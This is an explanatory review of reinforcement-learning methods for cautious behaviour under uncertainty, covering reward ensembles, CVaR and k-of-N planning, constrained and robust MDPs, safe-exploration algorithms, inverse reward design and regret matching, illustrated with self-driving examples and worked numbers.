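# Learned uncertainty and cautious reinforcement learning without hand-specified safety constraints

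## Caution, uncertainty and safety information in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that earned more. Much research on the safety of such agents concerns what they do in situations that their training never covered. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that has learned to drive from experience and meets a snow-covered road for the first time. Snow makes driving more hazardous and also changes how the road looks. A person with no experience of snow and no rule about it would probably still slow down, but current learning algorithms, according to the paper, do not develop this habit. Engineers can and do add such rules by hand, while a smaller line of research examines whether the agent could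 work out for itself when to be careful, and how.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent observes a state (the car's position and speed, the look of the road) and picks an action, such as braking or changing lane. The environment then moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and the agent receives a reward, a single number. "Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called a policy, and it assigns a probability to each action in each state.

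In symbols, a finite discounted MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ that is at least 0 and less than 1. The reward function r(s, a, s′) scores each transition, and π(a | s) is the policy. Mohammedalamen and colleagues judge a policy by its normalised discounted return:

v(π; r) = (1 − γ) · E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

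Here rᵢ is the reward at step i, and E is the average over the randomness in the policy and the environment. The discount factor γ gives near rewards more weight than distant ones. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. The factor 1 − γ only rescales the sum, so that an agent with a reward of 1 at every step has a return of 1. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, which suits one-shot decisions such as labelling a picture.

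Snow can make this description wrong in two ways. It changes the transitions, because braking takes a longer distance, and it puts the agent in states for which it has never received a reward. Mohammedalamen and colleagues deal only with uncertainty about rewards and assume that the agent knows the transitions, so their method covers only the second problem in their own example. They split the agent's world into a familiar MDP, which has rewards, and a novel MDP, for which they define no reward function. The agent stops learning after training, and they observe its behaviour in the novel MDP without giving it any feedback. Because they have no reward function to score this behaviour, they judge qualitatively whether it is cautious.

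### Why one reward estimate leads to full speed

An ordinary agent handles a new state by extrapolating. It fits a reward model, a learned function that predicts the reward for a state and action, and then follows the policy with the highest predicted return. This works well on familiar roads, but many functions fit the same data. Suppose that every training road was dark tarmac and that faster driving always earned more. In one function that fits, reward rises with speed everywhere. In another, reward rises with speed on dark surfaces but falls steeply with speed on white ones. Both match every recorded reward exactly. They differ only on white roads, where there are no records, so the agent cannot tell from the data which is right. If it happens to keep the first function, it will drive at full speed in the snow.

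Choosing the action with the highest estimated value also tends to select overestimates. Suppose an agent can choose between one dependable action of modest value and ten unfamiliar actions that are all in truth worse. If each unfamiliar action has an independent one-in-five chance of being estimated above the dependable one, the chance that at least one looks better is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, in which case the agent will choose a worse action. Rigter (2023), in the Oxford thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describes the same effect in agents that learn from a fixed dataset, where the policy systematically exploits the largest errors in its value estimates. An agent that keeps learning would try the overrated action, receive a poor reward and revise the estimate, but an agent that has stopped learning cannot correct itself this way.

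### Randomness and lack of knowledge

To slow down on snow, an agent needs some measure of what it has not learned, separate from ordinary chance. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, which remains however much the agent learns. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Mohammedalamen and colleagues illustrate both with a die. The agent may be unsure which number will come up, which is aleatoric, and also unsure about the die's probabilities, which is epistemic.

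An extreme case makes the difference plain. One die is fair, and thousands of throws have confirmed it. Another always lands on the same face, but nobody knows which face. Before the first throw, every number has a one-in-six chance with either die. After one throw there is nothing left to learn about the rigged die, while the fair one is as unpredictable as before. The usual measure splits the total in the same way:

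H(Y) = H(Y | J) + I(J; Y)

Y is the outcome and J is the unknown fact about the world, here the die's hidden bias. The aleatoric part, H(Y | J), is the uncertainty that would remain if J were known. The epistemic part, the mutual information I(J; Y), is the uncertainty that knowing J would remove. Both dice start with a total uncertainty of log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits, which is all aleatoric for the fair die and all epistemic for the rigged one.

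Whether more data could reduce epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which all training data come from one region and a hidden coin flip determines the labels only in another. Data from the first region contain no information about the flip, so uncertainty about the second region stays at one bit however large the dataset grows, yet a single observation from the second region removes it. Similarly, a million more miles on dry roads may not reduce the car's uncertainty about snow as one afternoon of winter driving would.

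The distinction between the two terms is also not always clear. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin toss normally counts as random, yet someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance. The classification therefore depends on the model of the situation. Different definitions of epistemic uncertainty can even give opposite answers. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers quantify uncertainty, shows that when an agent has narrowed the possibilities down to two definite but contradictory ones, a measure of disagreement can be at its maximum while a measure based on the number of surviving possibilities is close to zero. Disagreement seems more useful for caution, since a car left with "snow is harmless" and "snow is deadly" has good reason to slow down.

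Aversion to random outcomes is a poor substitute for aversion to the unfamiliar. An agent that is averse to randomness will avoid a fair die even though it knows the odds, and may avoid a familiar junction because waiting times there vary. It may not slow down for snow, because a single reward model can give a steady but wrong prediction for a snow-covered road. Where rewards are deterministic, the agent has no randomness to avoid, so it behaves just like one that extrapolates. The survey *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes purely epistemic dangers, such as a fixed obstacle, which an agent can avoid once it knows enough, from actions that can backfire even when the agent fully understands the world.

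### Giving weight to the bad cases

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average return and ignores the spread around it. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases. For example, eight equally likely returns of 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 6, 2 and −6 have an average of 6. The worst quarter consists of 2 and −6, so the CVaR at 25% is −2. At 50% it is the average of 8, 6, 2 and −6, which is 2.5. A policy that always returned 5 would have a lower average but a higher CVaR at both levels.

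CVaR also depends on how bad the worst cases are. If the −6 became −600, the cut-off for the worst quarter would still be 2, but the CVaR would drop to −299. Rigter notes that central banks recommend CVaR for assessing financial risk.

Maximising CVaR can produce either kind of aversion, depending on which returns it is calculated from. If the eight numbers are the returns from eight runs through one known environment, the resulting policy avoids bad luck. If they are one policy's average returns under eight different reward functions that all fit the training data, maximising CVaR protects the agent against being wrong about the reward.

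To make the second list, the agent needs a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible reward functions or environments. For images and other large inputs, a belief is usually too hard to compute exactly. A common approximation is an ensemble of several neural networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights, usually with the examples in a different order. The networks tend to converge on the same answer where the data determine it. Elsewhere their predictions can spread apart, and the spread is used as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

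Suppose five networks predict rewards of 4, 3, 3, 2 and −7 for driving at full speed on snow, and 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 for crawling. Full speed has the higher average overall, 1 against 0.6, but crawling has the higher average over the two worst predictions, 0 against −2.5. Mohammedalamen and colleagues use a rule of this type called k-of-N, which draws N models from the agent's belief and optimises for the average of the k worst.

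A robust policy is chosen to do well under the unfavourable models in a set of possible models. The strictest version maximises the expected return in the worst model. Rigter observes that this is averse to epistemic uncertainty but neutral towards randomness, because it uses only the average return within each model. It can also be far too conservative, giving up performance in nearly every model to do better in one that is very unlikely.

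Pessimism, more broadly, means valuing an uncertain option below its average estimate, either by subtracting a penalty that grows with the spread of the ensemble's predictions or by taking the lowest prediction. Researchers who want agents to explore do the reverse. DEVOTE, the algorithm in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026), uses epistemic uncertainty to steer an agent towards novel states, where it has most to learn. This makes sense in training, where mistakes yield information, but much less sense for a car that is carrying passengers and no longer learning.

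### A definition of caution

Mohammedalamen and colleagues define caution as "risk aversion in the face of epistemic uncertainty remaining after repeated interactions" in training. They start from human behavior in unfamiliar settings, such as seeking oversight when it is available, preferring the more certain of two similarly promising options, or staying where mistakes have less serious consequences. The definition excludes aversion to chance itself and to uncertainty that training has already resolved, so a cautious agent should behave almost normally in familiar situations.

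The general idea goes back at least to *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which developed agents averse to the risk that comes from not knowing their environment, as distinct from the environment's randomness. Robustness alone does not guarantee caution. In an earlier version of the cautious-learning paper, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) warn that the result depends critically on the agent's belief. If all five networks in the snow example had extrapolated in the same optimistic way, even the worst prediction would have favoured full speed.

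### Where caution can come from

One source is supplied safety information, which is anything task-specific that a designer writes in about danger. It may be a constraint the agent must not violate, a cost signal, a list of safe states or a designated safe action. The robotaxi company Waymo prepares for winter largely by deliberate engineering of this kind. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes tens of thousands of miles of driving in snowy places, a system that can tell snow, slush and ice from normal road, and automatic changes to speed and braking when traction drops. The system learns from those miles, but people decided that snow mattered and chose to drive where they would find it.

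Safety information supplied by people is weakest in situations they did not foresee, or foresaw badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, states that the car detected potentially untraversable water and proceeded at reduced speed. *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026) reported that the flood washed the car into a creek. Slowing down is sensible on snow but does not help in water too deep to cross. Waymo supplied further safety information, in the form of operating restrictions, later that day.

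Caution can also make a deployed system less useful. In November 2026, the company stopped its San Francisco Bay Area rides ahead of a storm (ABC News, 2026). Stopping the rides removed the risk of passengers drowning in a robotaxi, but it also left people unable to use the service to get home.

With a supplied belief, the designer shapes a prior or a set of possible models so that the agent is unsure where it should be. For the car, the set might include a model in which white roads are slippery. The agent can then work out a suitable speed without the designer specifying one, but the designer still has to think of white roads in advance.

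A learned belief is a distribution that the agent forms from its own training data by a generic method, such as an ensemble, so designers don't have to specify particular hazards such as snow. They still choose the reward function, the networks and the degree of pessimism. Mohammedalamen and colleagues leave k and N to the practitioner because some applications call for more caution than others.

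Learning caution reduces the need for designers to foresee dangers, but it takes substantial computation and enough data. Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 networks for each of their image experiments, at about 50 hours of GPU time apiece, even though the images were small. With only 1% of the training set, greater robustness no longer produced caution because the networks had not yet learned which action reliably gave reward. Cautious agents also lose some reward, both in familiar situations and in unfamiliar ones that turn out to be harmless.

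The harm from unnoticed failures is harder to estimate. An engineer can read a list of rules and notice that floods are missing, but can't tell from agreement among an ensemble's members that something is missing. Young proves that under one training regime, disagreement shrinks to zero while the real uncertainty stays positive. Under another regime, closer to the usual practice of training an ensemble once on a fixed dataset, disagreement reflects the random starting weights, and a training setting determines its scale.

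## Methods that are given constraints, safe actions or beliefs

The standard way to write safety rules into reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process. Besides the reward r, the agent receives a cost c at each step, and it must keep the expected total cost below a limit d:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_r(π) is the expected sum of rewards under the policy π, and J_c(π) is the expected sum of costs. For the car on the snowy road, the designers would need a cost function, such as one point for every second in which the wheels slip, and a limit, perhaps an average of two points per trip. The car would also need a way to observe the cost, for instance by comparing its wheel speed with its speed over the ground.

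The cost makes slipping bad but doesn't tell the car that white, snowy roads cause it, so the car normally has to find out by slipping. In many algorithms, the agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, and the algorithm raises λ while the measured cost is above the limit and lowers it again afterwards. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that many methods for constrained problems ensure safety only once learning has converged. If the training roads were all dry, λ settles at a value that suits dry roads.

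Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) point out in *BCPPO* that a limit on average cost also permits rare disasters. A policy that has zero cost on 95% of trips and a cost of L on the rest stays within a limit of d whenever 0.05 × L is at most d. If each second of sliding counts as one point and the limit is two points, one trip in twenty could include 40 seconds of sliding.

Their remedy adds learned uncertainty to the written cost. Five networks predict future cost, and the agent is penalized in proportion to their disagreement. The penalty applies only while λ is above zero, so the disagreement has no effect on a car comfortably within its limit. In 175 training runs on five simulated tasks, none of the six rival methods had both a higher average return and a lower tail cost than BCPPO on any task. The cost in these tests was artificial. It added a small amount for forceful actions and a spike whenever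 the length of the agent's observation vector exceeded 15. Hou and colleagues meant it as a stress test, and the threshold has no common physical meaning across the five tasks.

### Exploring outwards from a safe start

If a machine could break early in training, a constraint that holds only after training does little to protect it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents SafeMDP, an algorithm meant to keep the agent safe at every step while it learns. SafeMDP needs a safety function, which assigns each state a number that the agent can measure by going there, and a threshold h below which that number must never fall. The designers also supply a set of starting states that they know to be safe, and the agent must know in advance where each action leads.

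The agent estimates the rest with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby states tend to have similar values. After each measurement it yields a best guess and a margin of error for every unvisited state, narrow near the measured states and wide far from them. SafeMDP also assumes a maximum rate L at which safety can change with distance. A state s counts as safe if some state s′ in the existing safe set satisfies

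l(s′) − L · dist(s, s′) ≥ h

where l(s′) is the bottom of the margin of error at s′. If l(s′) is 0.9, h is 0.5 and safety can fall by at most 0.1 per metre, everything within four metres of s′ counts as safe.

The agent must also be able to reach the new state through safe states and get back again, since a state can be safe in itself but impossible to leave safely, like the level floor of a crater. Among the states that pass these tests and might enlarge the safe area, the agent travels to the one it is most uncertain about, takes a measurement and repeats the calculation. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions hold, the agent stays above the threshold throughout with a probability the designer can set. Under the same assumptions, they prove that it eventually maps everything it could have reached safely, up to a chosen accuracy.

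They tested the algorithm on elevation maps of Mars, with a simulated rover in an area of 120 by 70 metres. The rover on which they modelled it can climb slopes of up to 30°, but they set the limit at 25°, a rise of 47 cm per metre. In 525 iterations, the simulated rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and attempted no unsafe moves. A version without the slope limit crossed the rim of a crater and attempted an unsafe move, and a version without the requirement to be able to return got stuck early on.

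To get this result, Turchetta and colleagues tuned their assumptions about the terrain, such as the 14.5-metre scale over which heights resemble each other, so that the rover was both safe and able to progress. They also used a less conservative margin of error than the theorem prescribes. A car would need similar assumptions about grip. It would also need to know its braking distance beforehand, and snow changes that distance.

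### Learning where collisions happen

Designers can supply a safe action instead of a safe place. A hand-designed controller takes over when a learned predictor predicts danger. The safe action can also be asking a mentor (a person or trusted policy) to choose for the agent. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, object that an ordinary predictor gives no meaningful answer for inputs unlike its training data. It may classify a dangerous place as safe, and then the controller never takes over. The controller must also be able to bring the machine to safety from any situation in which it takes over.

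Their own method has no such controller. An ensemble of networks looks at a camera image and a planned sequence of movements and predicts whether the robot will collide. Each network learns from a different random resample of the data, and the method also switches off random units in each network to get more varied predictions. If f is the raw output before the logistic function σ turns it into a probability, the planner uses

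P = σ(mean of f + λ · standard deviation of f)

and multiplies P by a collision cost proportional to the square of the speed. For example, a mean of −3 gives a collision probability of about 5% if all the networks agree. If their standard deviation is 2 and λ is 1, the planner uses 27% instead. To keep the collision term unchanged, the robot would have to drive about 2.4 times more slowly. Slowness in unfamiliar places therefore follows from the formula without a rule about which places are unfamiliar.

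The designers still had to specify that collisions are bad and that faster ones are worse. The method learns only the uncertainty about where collisions will happen. Nothing in the method would make it avoid a puddle that ruins the electronics unless someone counted that damage as a collision.

In simulation, a quadrotor had to fly past a cylinder at 0.5 metres per second. With λ at zero, it reached nearly the desired speed but crashed at high speed along the way. With λ above zero, it crashed at lower speeds. Kahn and colleagues then replaced the standard deviation with a constant to test whether any extra pessimism would work as well. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not improve safety and made the quadrotor fly worse, while 100 made it much safer but barely able to do its task. Raising the collision penalty did not help either, perhaps because even a large penalty has little effect when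 the predicted probability of a collision is close to zero.

With the uncertainty term, the real quadrotor had substantially fewer collisions, especially fast ones, but took longer to approach its target speed of 1.6 metres per second. A small radio-controlled car, driven for about 15 minutes per experiment, had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second with the term and performed its task about as well. That figure combines only two experiments, and the car still collided in about 30% of its final runs both with and without the term. Kahn and colleagues warn that overestimating uncertainty would leave a robot "perpetually scared", and suspect that overestimation may partly explain why the quadrotor flew slowly.

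### Beliefs that designers shape

The methods so far tell the agent what counts as harm. Designers can instead tell it what it does not know. In a robust Markov decision process, they replace each transition probability with a set of possible ones, and the agent plans for the worst member of the set:

V(s) = maxₐ min_p Σ p(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) is the value of state s, the sum runs over possible next states s′, and p ranges over the designers' set for that state and action. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) proved that the main results of ordinary planning still hold if the sets have a property called rectangularity, which roughly means that the worst case for one state and action does not restrict the worst case for another. This can make the agent too cautious, since it may prepare for worst cases that could never occur together, such as a wind that blows against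 the car whichever way it turns.

The agent's caution depends on the numbers in the set. Suppose that full speed on a white road earns 10 if the car keeps its grip and −100 if it skids, while crawling always earns 4. If the designers put the chance of a skid between 1% and 20%, the worst-case expected reward for full speed is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the car crawls. If they put it between 1% and 5%, the worst case is 4.5, so the car drives at full speed. The car switches to crawling when the upper end of the range exceeds about 5.5%.

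*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) aims to cover dangers that the designer has overlooked. In its example, an engineer builds a robot for grass and dirt paths and writes a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so the reward has no penalty for it, and an ordinary robot that treats the reward as complete drives through it. The paper's method instead has the robot treat the reward as evidence of what she wanted, interpreted in light of the places she wrote it for.

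This takes an assumed model of the designer. Let w* be the weights she truly puts on features such as time, grass and lava, w̃ the weights she wrote down, and φ the totals of these features along a route. The probability that she writes w̃ is then

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ])

where the average is over the routes the robot would take in the training world if it followed w̃. Designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour where they tested them, and β sets how good at this the robot takes them to be. The robot then works backwards with Bayes' rule from w̃ to a distribution over w*.

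If no route in the training world crosses lava, the lava total is always zero, and the true weight on lava drops out of the formula. The robot's belief about lava therefore stays as wide as its prior. Its belief about grass narrows, because the written reward affected how much grass the robot crossed.

Even with a wide belief about the weight, the robot has to plan for the bad cases to stay out of the lava, because good and bad guesses can cancel out in the average.

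Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design with risk-averse planning in Lavaland, a grid of grass, dirt, target and lava squares. The designer's reward worked well in a training map without lava, and the robot then had to cross a map with lava. A robot that followed the written reward literally went straight through the lava, while one that used their method went around it. Their method also avoided lava in a harder version, where the designer had not built a lava detector and the robot had to work from raw features that varied with the terrain. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings, and the robot chose a target on which both agreed.

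These experiments show that a robot can avoid a danger that its designer left out, although only in a small artificial world. The designer still supplies a good deal, including the training world, the space of possible rewards and the value of β. The exact calculation is intractable in general, because it compares the reward she wrote with all the others she might have written, and each comparison requires solving a planning problem. Because the robot plans for bad cases, it will avoid an unfamiliar terrain if the prior on that terrain includes strongly negative weights, even if the terrain is harmless gravel.

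### Learned dynamics with a written definition of failure

Recent work on robots tends to combine the two approaches. The agent learns its uncertainty about the environment's dynamics, and people specify which outcomes count as failure.

Vignola and colleagues start from a constrained decision process in which the agent does not know the dynamics, the function that gives the next state. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws M possible versions of the dynamics from a belief and looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that stays within the cost limit in all of them. This resembles k-of-N with k set to 1, applied to cost instead of reward. Another constraint makes the agent gather information by requiring its route to pass through enough uncertainty to be worth learning from, but the agent may choose only policies that are safe in all M versions. As data accumulate, the algorithm trims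 the sampled versions to fit the data, and more policies become available.

With a Gaussian process as the belief, Vignola and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode with high probability. The proof assumes a prior model whose error has a known bound, and at least one policy that is safe under everything the prior allows. It also requires at least one sampled model to be close to the truth, which can take many samples. If a sample had a one-in-ten chance of being close in each dimension of the state, a four-dimensional system would need about 30,000 samples for 95% confidence, and a seven-dimensional one about 30 million. They found that far fewer were enough in practice, and used 30.

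On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within its limits throughout training and came close to the best possible return. When the constraint applied only to the average prediction, the agent broke the limit on both tasks. These runs used a convenient sampling method that the proofs do not cover, though an ablation with the covered method also had no violations. A version with neural networks stayed within its limits on five larger simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, with 25 runs per task.

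They also ran the neural version on a real radio-controlled race car, which makes 60 decisions a second and has to reach a target behind a stack of tyres. The safety constraint limited the kinetic energy that the car lost in collisions to 15, which allowed light contact. The car began with 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but slow policy, or about seven minutes of driving, and then learned for 75 episodes. Over three repetitions, it earned more reward than the initial policy and stayed within the safety limit. A version that used only the ensemble's average lost more energy in collisions. The car's ensemble had five members, and none of the theorems apply to it.

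*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dyna-SAuR, which needs less prior knowledge. The designers specify a set of failure states and supply some initial data. An ensemble of seven networks learns the dynamics, and the algorithm treats a state and action as "certain" when the networks' predictions of the next state differ little. It then trains a safety filter inside the learned model, with a reward of 1 for each step that stays both safe and certain. A step that fails either condition gets −100 and ends the run. In each state, the filter rules out part of the range of actions, and if the policy picks a forbidden action, the agent takes the nearest allowed one.

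Once the filter has passed an evaluation, the agent acts in the real environment, the ensemble learns from the new data, and the region where its predictions are certain grows. The next filter can then be less strict. The failure set does not specify causes, so the filter may keep a robot off a strange surface that nobody listed, if the ensemble's predictions for that surface differ.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks with ten runs each. In one, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a target near the end of its track, and failed if it left the track or the pole tilted too far. In the other, a two-legged walker failed if its height or the angle of its torso left a fixed range. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than the other methods on both tasks, and at most one per run with the cart. Of the three safety methods, it had the highest return with the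 cart and matched the better of the other two with the walker. A method with no safety mechanism had a higher return on both tasks.

The failure counts exclude failures during initial data collection, which took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4,000,000 for the walker. The walker's total is 100 times the number of steps it gathers in one round of the algorithm. Eisele and colleagues collected this data without safety constraints, though logs from another controller could replace it. They gave the other methods the same number of steps before counting failures, so the comparison is fair, but someone training a real walking robot this way would have to accept any falls during those four million steps.

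For the cart, they also checked whether predictions were accurate in the certain region. On a grid of states in one training run, every state and action in that region had a one-step prediction error below 0.01. The accurate region was considerably larger than the certain one, so the filter was conservative. With the walker, the certain region grew less and the return stagnated, and they conclude that the method still has trouble expanding the region efficiently in many dimensions.

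*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble of learned dynamics models but does not use their disagreement. It combines the models with a barrier function, a formula h, written by the designer, that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Each action must keep h from falling by more than a set fraction per step. If h is the distance to a wall and the fraction is 10%, a robot ten metres away may come no closer than nine metres in the next step. Narava, Verma and colleagues add a margin for uncertainty, and report returns comparable to existing methods with significantly fewer violations. The margin averages the noise that each network estimates and has no term for disagreement between networks, so five networks that confidently predict five different outcomes on snow would add nothing to it.

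### What designers have to supply

The methods differ in how much people must know about the danger beforehand.

| Method | What designers write about danger | What else they supply | What the agent works out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained decision process | A cost function and a limit | A way to observe the cost | A policy that meets the limit |
| Turchetta and colleagues | A safety function and threshold | Safe starting states, smoothness assumptions, known transitions | Which other states are safe |
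| Kahn and colleagues | A collision cost that rises with speed | Approximate vehicle dynamics, a degree of caution | Where collisions are likely |
| Iyengar | Sets of possible transition probabilities | The reward | A policy for the worst case |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Nothing about the new danger | A reward, the training world, a model of the designer | What the designer may have meant |
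| Vignola and colleagues | A cost and a limit | A prior model and a safe policy, or initial data | The dynamics |
| Eisele and colleagues | A set of failure states | Initial data | The dynamics and a safety filter |

The best argument for giving an agent so much information in advance is that safety guarantees seem to require it. Vignola and colleagues write that no policy can be certified as safe "without structural assumptions on the unknown dynamics", and Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration hopeless unless the agent starts in a safe place. An agent that knows nothing cannot rule out that its first action is fatal. However, the guarantees apply to idealised versions of the algorithms. Turchetta and colleagues loosened their margin of error for the Mars test, and Vignola and colleagues used far fewer samples than a rigorous bound could require. Anyone using either system in practice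 would therefore be relying mostly on the experiments.

Written constraints are also easier to audit. The walker's failure set is four inequalities, and an inspector could check in a minute whether they are sensible. The filter that enforces them is a neural network, so the inspector could not check it the same way.

Supplied knowledge also reduces the data a method needs. A designer who writes "slow down on snow" needs no recordings of snow. SafeMDP, which is given the transitions and much about the terrain, mapped a patch of Mars in 525 iterations, while Dyna-SAuR needed millions of steps for the walker before its safe learning could begin. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a designer who cannot collect enough data has good reason to write down what they know.

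The main argument against these methods is that nobody can list every hazard. Waymo, for example, prepares carefully for bad weather but had no rule that kept its car out of a flood in San Antonio. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from a similar premise, that the designer's true preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so the agent always optimises an approximation.

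Some of the experiments measure the effect of a missing or badly chosen constraint. Without the slope limit, the Mars rover attempted an unsafe climb, and without the return requirement, it got stuck. Constraints can also be too strict. The upper limit on the walker's height restricts how high it can jump, which lowers the return it could achieve, and Kahn and colleagues' largest constant penalty made the quadrotor safe but nearly useless. In all these cases the experimenters knew the right constraint and could remove or change it, so the tests don't measure how often designers in practice leave out a constraint they have not thought of. They also don't measure the designers' own time, although Eisele and colleagues report the computing time for their whole project, 9,791 GPU hours.

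The list is much shorter if it contains outcomes instead of causes. "Do not collide and do not leave the road" covers snow, ice, spilled oil and the flood, because the flood carried the car off the road. A filter like Dyna-SAuR's might have stopped the car at the water's edge if its ensemble's predictions of how a car moves in a flood had disagreed.

A method that relies on given constraints would not help with outcomes that nobody thought to write down. A car that parks across the entrance of a fire station has not collided with anything or left the road, and its model of the dynamics may be perfectly accurate. The car would have to be uncertain about the reward to hesitate there.

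## From an ensemble of reward models to a cautious policy

A self-driving car with no rule about fire stations could still be cautious about blocking one if it could estimate its uncertainty about the reward and act on that estimate. Mohammedalamen and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with an ensemble of neural networks, then use it to learn a policy with an algorithm that earlier researchers had used for poker.

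In the simplest task, the agent sees a picture and chooses one of eleven actions. In training, every picture is a handwritten digit. Ten actions are guesses at the digit, which earn 1 if correct and 0 if not, and the eleventh always earns 0.25. The eleventh represents asking for help, but the agent sees only its number. After training, the agent gets pictures of clothes or letters and receives no more rewards.

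### A belief made of networks

Mohammedalamen and colleagues train all 2,000 networks in their ensemble on the same 60,000 digits, and each network learns to predict the reward for every action.

In principle, the agent could form its belief using Bayes' rule, starting from a prior over reward functions and raising the probability of those that fit the data to get a posterior. The researchers instead treat each trained network as if it were one random draw from a posterior. They call the resulting belief "posterior-like" because nobody wrote down a prior. The prior is implicit in the architecture, the starting weights and the training method, and nobody considered shoes when choosing them.

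The networks predict a reward for each action on each new picture, and the agent works out a policy from these predictions.

### Planning for the k worst models

Suppose the picture is a shoe, the agent draws four networks, and there are only two possible guesses, A and B. The networks predict these rewards:

| Model | Guess A | Guess B | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
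| 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The k-of-N rule values an action by the average of its k lowest predictions:

| k | Guess A | Guess B | Help | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.25 | A |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | A |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | Help |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | Help |

An agent that averages over all four models guesses A because two of them rate it very highly. It still guesses A when the most favourable model is left out. At k = 2, both high ratings drop out and help becomes the best choice. No random mixture of actions beats the best single action at any of these settings.

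The worst models depend on the policy. For A they are models 2 and 4, while for B they are models 1 and 3. The algorithm therefore can't draw up a list of bad models at the start, and has to look for them again whenever the policy changes. It begins with a policy that chooses every action equally often and repeats five steps:

1. Draw N networks that this run has not used yet.
2. Calculate the current policy's return under each one, and find the k lowest.
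3. Average those k reward functions into a single one.
4. For each action, calculate how much more it would have earned under this average than the policy did, and add the difference to a running total.
5. Change the policy to favour actions with positive totals, then return to step 1.

The experiments use at most N = 20 and run for 100 rounds, which accounts for the 2,000 networks. Because each round has new models, the policy has to do well against the whole belief, not just four particular networks.

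The ranking in step 2 uses the return over all the states the policy faces, which can hide disagreement between the networks. Suppose one network predicts 0 for guessing on a shoe and 0.8 for guessing on a coat, and another predicts the reverse. If the agent plans for each picture separately with k = 1, the worst prediction for guessing is 0 both times, so it asks for help twice. If it plans for both pictures together, guessing on both averages 0.4 under either network, so it guesses twice. Mohammedalamen and colleagues test both arrangements and find that the agent is much more cautious when it plans for one picture at a time.

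### Regret matching

The difference that the algorithm adds up in step 4 is called regret. An action's total regret is the amount by which always choosing that action would have beaten what the agent actually did. Regret matching, a rule that Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, chooses each action in proportion to its positive total regret:

π(a) = R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺(b)

R⁺(a) is the total regret for action a, or zero if the total is negative, and the sum runs over all actions b. If no action has a positive total, the agent picks an action uniformly at random.

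The shoe example with k = 2 illustrates the rule, assuming the same four models are used in every round. The agent starts by choosing A, B and help a third of the time each. Its expected rewards under the four models are 0.38, 0.22, 0.38 and 0.15, so models 2 and 4 are the worst two. Averaged over those two models, the reward is 0.05 for A, 0.25 for both B and help, and 0.18 for the agent's mixture. The regrets are −0.13 for A and +0.07 for each of the others, so in the next round the agent chooses B and help half the time each.

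For this new mixture, the worst models are 1 and 3. They give A an average of 0.85, so A's total regret rises to +0.57, while B's falls to −0.03 and the total for help rises to +0.17. In the third round, the agent chooses A 77% of the time. Models 2 and 4 are now the worst again, and A's total starts to fall.

Help's total regret never falls, because no policy can earn more than 0.25 under its own worst two models. Regret matching ensures that no action's total regret grows faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so help's average regret per round approaches zero. This requires the policies to earn close to 0.25 in most rounds, and only a policy of always asking for help earns 0.25.

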